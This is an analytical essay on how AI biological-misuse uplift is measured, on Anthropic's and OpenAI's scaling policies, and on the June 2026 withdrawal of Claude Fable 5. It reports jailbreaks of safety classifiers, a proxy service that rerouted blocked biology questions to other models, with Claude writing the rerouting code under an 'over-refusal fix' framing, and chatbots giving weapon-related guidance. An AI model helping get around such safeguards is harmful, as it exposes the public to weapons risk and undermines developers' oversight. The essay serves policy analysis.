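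The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has results that fall between the two studies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable set of instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Staff carried out some AI-written instructions in a real laboratory to check the scoring, but the novices only wrote instructions. The news site Transformer also reports, in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, that AISI's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. AISI has said that it hopes to publish more of this work. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how those studies compare with Hong's.

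The physical barrier may also shrink as laboratories automate. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model write the software for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in three trials.

### What each kind of evidence costs and shows

Multiple-choice tests, at the bottom of the ladder of evidence, are expensive to write but cost very little to run again on each new model. In an account published by METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, puts the cost of two leading biology tests at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. While models scored below experts, a low score was an inexpensive way to get evidence that a model was safe. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities. With scores this high, most of these tests can no longer clearly show that a model is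 safe. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that a novice could use it.

In the next kind of test, the tester asks for a full written plan or set of instructions, and experts, or software that follows their criteria, grade it. Designing the criteria takes specialists' time, and checking them in a laboratory takes more. The result shows whether the model, or a person using it, can produce a plan that looks workable on paper, but the grading can miss what makes real experiments difficult. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks that the company introduced in November 2026, partly because older tests rely on clean images chosen for publication and may leave out the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary work.

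Human trials are the first stage of testing that measures uplift directly. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, no more than a good multiple-choice test, but it took four people more than a year to set up and run. Righetti says the shortage is of people who can run such studies well, not of money. Most earlier trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists laboratory studies with eight and ten participants. Studies that small can detect only very large effects.

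Cases of real misuse are the strongest evidence that people want this help, but they come to light late and have no control group. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped several attempts that year by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). Some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories, according to *New York Times*, the Greek news site Enikos.gr's summary of that newspaper's analysis. The summary also quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, who considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited. Regulators cannot learn from either statement what those scientists could have done without a model, but the statements suggest that a trial with novices leaves out some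 of the people who matter most.

### Should a test result trigger legal duties?

The case for basing rules on capability tests is that a legal duty needs a trigger that comes before any attack, and a company's opinion of its own product is too easy to manipulate. A regulator can ask to see test results, and others can repeat the tests. Tests also spare users of weaker models the over-refusal that strict safeguards cause. Righetti adds that companies should start early, since recent classifiers for weapons-related questions probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that waits for a trial to show that it needs them will be months late.

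This assumes that there will be a warning. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that companies look for lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, but nothing guarantees that order. One improvement could produce both at once, or the dangerous ability could appear between two rounds of tests. Testing more often shortens the gap, and having safeguards ready limits the harm it could cause, but neither fully answers the objection.

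Barnett and Thiergart mainly argue that a test can prove a model has a dangerous capability but can't prove it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first try and all of them with repeated attempts. A regulator who relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

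The best reply is that testers looking for misuse only have to find what an attacker could, not everything a model can do. They also have advantages over attackers, such as specialist colleagues and versions of the model without safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that current testing meets the standard, especially against a hostile state. The advantage also disappears with open-weight models. And a law that requires only a test, without setting how hard testers must try, gives companies an incentive to test badly.

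Righetti counted four new leading models released while the trial was running, and by the time the results came out, the models that most participants had used were out of date. As Righetti himself says, the trial now describes the situation in mid-2025. He proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quick tests that companies run on every model in between. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate a new model's uplift from its test scores, and running a fresh trial whenever the estimate looks worrying. Both ideas depend on the link between scores and real uplift staying stable from one generation of models to the next, and in the case of Hong's trial, high scores misled most of the experts.

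Old trials can be useful if researchers keep good records. Rodriguez and colleagues could test 2026 models on decisions that the 2025 models had got wrong, without recruiting anybody. Active Site has also measured how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about for years, so the next trial will be easier to interpret.

### Compared with what?

A third position is that what a model can do matters less than what it adds to existing tools. Vaccaro and colleagues define this uplift as a ratio, *U* = *H*<sub>AI</sub> / *H*, where *H*<sub>AI</sub> is how well people do with the model and *H* is how well they do with the tools they already have. In Hong's trial *U* was 5.2 / 6.6, or 0.79. If *H* is zero and people succeed only with AI, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny. Measuring uplift is attractive to a regulator because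 a rule against chatbots repeating textbook material burdens students and researchers without hindering an attacker, who can read the textbook. Anthropic made essentially this complaint about GAO's test.

Choosing a baseline for such tests is difficult. In November 2026 the developer Reflection described a small trial in which novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a virus. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company compared its model, Beam, with a rival, Kimi K3, to judge how much extra risk Beam's release would bring. That comparison is sensible if Kimi K3 will remain available whatever Reflection does. But it doesn't measure how much Beam helps compared with the internet, and a model could add nothing beyond what Kimi K3 offers and still add a great deal beyond what the internet offers. The trial was also too small for statistical significance and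 involved no laboratory work.

If every developer compares its model with the latest rival, the total risk can rise without anyone being responsible for it. Four releases that each improve novices' chances by 20% over the one before would together roughly double them (1.2<sup>4</sup> is about 2.07), though no single release looked important. A fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, avoids this, but it also holds a developer responsible for risks that its competitors have already created. A regulator probably needs both comparisons, using the fixed baseline to judge how dangerous the technology has become and the latest rival to judge whether blocking a particular release would help.

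Uplift also depends on whom the researchers recruit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but they had deliberately recruited people with very little experience. Righetti thinks trials with teams of experts are essential but will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at something new is hard to define.

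### What a failed refusal means for a regulator

The extra harm from a model is roughly the number of people who try to misuse it, times the chance that they get past the safeguards, times the amount by which the model raises their chance of success. Suppose 100 people try and half get past the safeguards. If the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 5%, it adds two successful attacks on average. If it raises their chance only to 1.2%, it adds 0.1. Halving the share of people who get past the safeguards would prevent one attack in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The same reasoning supports scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it gives the attacker, and not just by whether the model answered.

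When uplift is small, a failed refusal is stronger evidence of the company's poor control of its product than of danger to the public. A regulator could reasonably ask for an explanation but should hesitate to demand stricter refusals, which would mostly burden legitimate users. To rely on this argument, the regulator needs a trial that was large enough to detect a worrying effect, used current models and included the kind of people it is worried about. Hong's trial came closer to meeting these conditions than any other public study in biology, but it is too old to serve as evidence about the models on sale in December 2026.

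When uplift is large, even rare failures matter. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded against 5% of the internet group. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A major outbreak meant one that killed at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion, so the extra 0.4 percentage points amounts to at least 400 expected deaths or $4 billion in expected costs that year. These are guesses, and the forecasters had already misjudged the first trial. But if the estimates are even roughly right, a regulator would be justified in requiring several layers of safeguards and evidence that they hold up against persistent attackers, and in delaying a release until the developer has both.

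The uplift is usually unknown, as it was with GAO's four chatbots. Treating a successful jailbreak as harmless until someone runs a trial would reward developers for not running one. A regulator can make the developer responsible for measuring the uplift and ask for temporary safeguards in the meantime. How strict those safeguards should be depends largely on whether the developer can undo the release. A company that hosts its own model can tighten them if a trial finds dangerous uplift, and Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A company that publishes the weights has to measure the uplift before release, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

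## Anthropic's and OpenAI's own rules on biological questions

A company's own promises largely determine whether it must tighten its safeguards after a bad trial result, a new jailbreak or an embarrassing news story. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that tie stronger safeguards to tests of what their models can do in biology, and both have since rewritten them. The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

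### Anthropic's policy up to May 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote then that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work could not keep up.

The second version, in October 2024, paired each capability threshold with the safeguards a model would need on reaching it. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which might miss new dangers or flag a model as dangerous too early. Instead, it would have to make the case that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic admitted that under the first version it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

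Anthropic first had to make a decision about its biology threshold in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models in internal tests at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers aimed narrowly at help with weapons, and later described the step as precautionary.

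The decision put the burden of proof on the developer, since doubt was enough to require the stronger safeguards. The laboratory trial run that summer was too small to show whether the precaution was necessary, and Anthropic would have had to wait nine months for its result.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed another part of the policy, so that its security against model theft no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The argument is fair, but the change leaves more of the protection to the classifiers.

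### The end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now recommends that the industry keep total risk low, but says it cannot commit to following that recommendation alone.

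Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. It says that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it gave up its promise to pause.

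Anthropic still commits to delaying a model if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both conditions apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. A model that could help design a new pathogen but lacked this ability would not meet either condition. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider it.

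In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

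### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Stand in for rare, world-class experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
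| What Anthropic promises | To maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections: classifiers, controls on trusted access, red-teaming, payments to outsiders who find flaws, and security against theft | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of request |
| What it recommends for the industry | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-funded and well-staffed groups, who should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably |

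At CB-1, Anthropic's own commitment nearly matches its recommendation to developers. It expects to meet that recommendation but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. At CB-2, it recommends that developers' safeguards withstand well-funded groups, which would include a government laboratory, but it promises only to extend safeguards at least as strong as its current ones to more subjects.

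Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the safeguards are adequate. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders meant to hold the company to its mission. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

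Anthropic's policy gives outsiders a limited role. The company must submit a Risk Report to independent reviewers only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for a review. Reaching a biology threshold does not by itself require a review. Each year a third party also checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

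The policy also applies only to catastrophes, so it has no threshold for a bombing like the one in GAO's test or for an ordinary poisoning. Anthropic's general usage rules cover those.

### How Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's difficult judgements in 2026 have been about CB-2, a threshold it reworded on 26 May. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier wording concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that the new wording requires a model to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification.

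In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but found the decision much less clear than for earlier models. The same assessment said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That finding would have been harder to reconcile with the judgment under the threshold's old wording. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a company invites suspicion when it redefines a threshold shortly before a model comes close to it.

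In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. That month it also placed Claude Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In November it again judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

Part of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 came from expert teams who worked with the model for up to 16 hours. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

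Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but asked what result would have changed it. The policy sets no numerical threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests would settle the matter. That is probably true, but it means an outsider who disagrees with a decision can hardly show that the company broke its rule.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, in June 2026, its classifiers blocked a wide range of dual-use biology, far more than the narrow set of weapons questions blocked in 2025. Many of the blocked requests were harmless. In August the company cut biology blocks by about 85%, but it still barred work in subjects such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

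Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 did, and Anthropic says the new model's safeguards are just as robust. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the weaker Claude Opus 5. Organisations that want the full model for such work can apply for trusted access to Mythos 5.2.

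### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, is simpler. The second version, from April 2025, deals with "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. In biology, the High level covers helping novices make known threats.

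OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development for one rated Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the second version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical safeguards. The High safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Unlike Anthropic's recommendations, this standard does not vary with how well funded the attacker is.

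OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, according to The Decoder, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. As at Anthropic, nobody outside the company can stop a release. OpenAI has also said it uses biological-threat experts in red-teaming.

OpenAI has its own clause about competitors, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports. It added this clause ten months before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, so by 2026 both companies had made part of their commitments depend on what others did. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document for its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach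 (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI treated biology as a serious risk early on. *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* (BABL AI) reports that in June 2025 the company said it would not release a model that reached the High threshold without strong safeguards, and that it would be unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. Nolan's (2025) *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* reports that a month later the company released ChatGPT Agent while warning that it might help novices create biological threats.

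### What scientists and journalists found in 2026

On 29 April 2026 the *New York Times* published accounts from scientists who had obtained alarming biological advice from chatbots. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told the paper that an AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. According to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how someone might release it. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared troubling exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and withheld others as too dangerous.

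These accounts are good evidence about safeguards, but they show little about uplift because both men knew what to ask and could tell a sound answer from a bad one, which a novice could not. Relman's case comes from red-teaming before release, which is meant to find such answers while the company can still act on them. Esvelt's is harder to excuse because all three chatbots he described came from developers with published safety policies. The experts still told the paper that a major biological attack was unlikely.

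The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 25 July that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer, and that some had received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although staff kept finding bad answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers.

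GPT-5 had done better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own biology tests, but with so many users, even a lower rate of dangerous answers means some people will still get them. The lowered rating is more troubling for the framework, because a High rating makes the safeguards compulsory, and whoever sets the rating can therefore remove that duty without changing the policy.

OpenAI suspended the users' accounts. It did not notify the authorities, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in an incident database.

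Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its biology classifiers had not run on any of the traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when it first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but a group of that size is closer to the general public than to a trusted-access programme. The disclosure is a point in favour of the Risk Reports, but the gap's eleven-month length suggests that nobody had checked where the promised safeguards were running.

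### Anthropic's five biology cases

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists using its models for dangerous research. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) withholds the names of the people, institutions and countries, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

The first case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A military institute was to carry out the work. Investigators then found a service that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not operate. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and later made the service send sensitive biology questions to other developers' more permissive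 models. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting because the operator had described it as a fix for over-refusal.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models restricted this work to two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which gave what Anthropic considered mostly clerical help. The safeguards worked as intended, though the researcher still exchanged thousands of messages with Claude.

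The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. Because one project aimed to weaken a virus, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for it, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Opus 5 now also receives the biology requests that Fable 5.2 blocks. Two other researchers redesigned venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes, and the classifiers allowed nearly all of this work. Anthropic says it intended this, because it built the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons.

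All five users were working scientists, most of them with some kind of state support. They therefore resembled the well-resourced attackers in CB-2, whom Anthropic has not promised to withstand. The company concludes that a classifier cannot distinguish good purposes from bad ones in such research, and that it can safely offer the strongest biological abilities only through trusted access.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of this. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the press repeats the company's unverifiable claims. WDBO notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and reports that its models are dangerous also make them look powerful. But the account includes several failures that a pure advertisement would have left out, such as the operator's quick return and Claude's help with the code.

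### After the answer: detection, bans and the police

Models refuse individual requests, but someone using one to develop a biological weapon would need to make many. OpenAI worked through how this might happen and found that it would take weeks or months of questions, according to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. That gives developers time to notice a pattern if they keep records. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, i-SCOOP reports.

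Developers usually close the account next, but the chikungunya case shows that this may achieve little on its own. Sharing the findings with other developers helps more, because a banned user can move to a competitor. Publishing cases lets regulators see patterns that no single company's users would reveal, though Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence of this kind.

The hardest decision is when to tell the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it may refer a case to them if human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, it said it would apply this test more flexibly. An imminence test suits a shooting better than a biological plot, which OpenAI estimates takes weeks or months to prepare. A report would be most useful in the first week of such a plot, when the threat is not yet imminent.

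Anthropic's September report contains no comparable test. The company says it shares information with authorities "where appropriate", suggests that it would report a user who openly stated an intention to do harm, and mentions police action only for the most extreme cases. It went further with the chikungunya project, telling governments about people who had stated no such intention. This discretion lets staff weigh the whole context, but users cannot know in advance what might get them reported.

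Reporting users to the police raises a privacy objection, because people ask chatbots things they would not ask anyone else, and most hazardous questions are innocent. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people who ask about toxins is planning an attack, and that a detection system flags 90% of the plotters and 1% of everyone else. Out of a million people, it would flag 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent users, so fewer than 1 report in 100 would concern a real plot. Human review can reduce the number of false reports, but staff would have to read users' conversations, which also intrudes on their privacy. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer users who threatened only themselves to the police, in order to protect their privacy. A sensible rule would require signs beyond the question itself, such as a stated target, attempts to buy materials or repeated evasion of bans, before a company gives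 a user's name to the police.

### Do voluntary rules hold?

The best argument for leaving such rules to companies is that they can act quickly. Anthropic began using its biology classifiers in May 2025, before any American law required a safety policy. It revised its safety policy four times between April and July 2026, and loosened Fable 5's blocking within about two months of release after seeing how many harmless requests were being stopped. If a legislature had fixed the original setting in law, it would probably not have corrected it yet. GovAI also says these company frameworks provided a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

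But a company can weaken its rules as quickly as it can strengthen them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company has to publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give outsiders notice or a chance to object.

Anthropic's defence, that one company cannot hold back an industry, is strongest for its promise to pause, because a long pause could push it out of the leading group of developers while doing little for public safety. The defence is much weaker for classifiers, which annoy some customers but do not stop a company from competing, and Anthropic did keep its classifier promise regardless of what its competitors do. The record so far suggests that voluntary rules last when keeping them does little harm to the company's business. Pauses,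 delayed releases and strict refusals in a profitable subject do more harm, so the public has most reason to want those commitments backed by law.

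## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak, June 2026

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release, though Anthropic saw no reason to do so. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that made the model do computer-security work its safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic answered that weaker models could do the same work. The government lifted its order 18 days later without publishing any standard for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model.

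### The executive order and the release

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals mostly with the government's own defences against hackers, but one section concerns new AI models. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring a model's hacking ability and to design a framework under which developers could volunteer their models for review. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump added that the section did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

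The order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's trusted-access programme for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used.

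Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped to red-team these safeguards for thousands of hours, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also warned at launch that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that testers would find narrower ones.

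### The shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak of the new model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

The two sides describe the Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that it refused. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, without further details. Both accounts could be largely true, because officials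 may have pressed for hours without handing over their evidence. Anthropic says they had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. The company's other models stayed online.

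Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

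### Does a jailbreak matter if weaker models can do the same?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might use to break in. For one of them, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to other models, its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's least capable.

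If those tests are right, an attacker could have got the same results from several other products, so withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody from this kind of help. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained. She said the model had helped with ordinary defensive work, and that defenders need such help to keep up with attackers. Her account is useful because few outsiders had seen the report, though Anthropic had shown it to her. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

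The government's case rested on what the jailbreak might lead to. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily jailbreak the safeguards, the risk could be large enough that the government would intervene if any other technology posed it. Sacks went further and said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

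The disagreement therefore depends on which requests the technique would have worked on. If it worked only on routine requests that the safeguards blocked out of caution, the result was harmless. If it would also have worked on much harder tasks, the flaws listed in Amazon's report were only the examples its researchers happened to collect. Running those examples on weaker models cannot settle the question, because it doesn't test what else the researchers could have obtained. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. The government did not publicly disclose any specific threat, so outsiders had nothing to compare with Anthropic's statement.

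Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. On 12 June it described a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities and did not mention any exploit code. It mentioned the code in its account of 30 June. The omission does not defeat Anthropic's argument, because weaker models could write the same code, but it shows why officials might not have wanted to rely on the company's description of its own failure.

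The most authoritative judgement came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with what Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports him as saying that the order rested on the department's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and that this kind of assessment was CAISI's job. Without a published assessment, the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Perhaps CAISI thought the safeguards strong and officials still found the remaining risk too high, or perhaps CAISI's view changed after further tests.

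### Was the motive political?

Some critics thought the jailbreak was a pretext for the June order. The administration and Anthropic had been in dispute for months over safeguards on military uses of Claude, and earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were probably not very frightened by the model and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more cautious, calling the order at best an overreaction if Anthropic's account is accurate.

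Some evidence counts against a purely political motive. Within two weeks the administration had also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. An official told Axios that no other model had yet reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the order named only one company. But the administration only made a request to OpenAI, while its order to Anthropic carried criminal penalties. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether this difference came from the models, how cooperative each company was, or the earlier quarrel.

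### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence relies on what it calls a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model receives 10,000 requests about computer security, 100 of them harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier might block 90 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it might block 99 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones. A developer that chooses the wide margin stops nine more harmful requests and knowingly accepts 1,800 more refusals for people doing ordinary work.

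Users noticed the model's safeguards at once. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards a little too "trigger-happy", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it expected the frustration and accepted it so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

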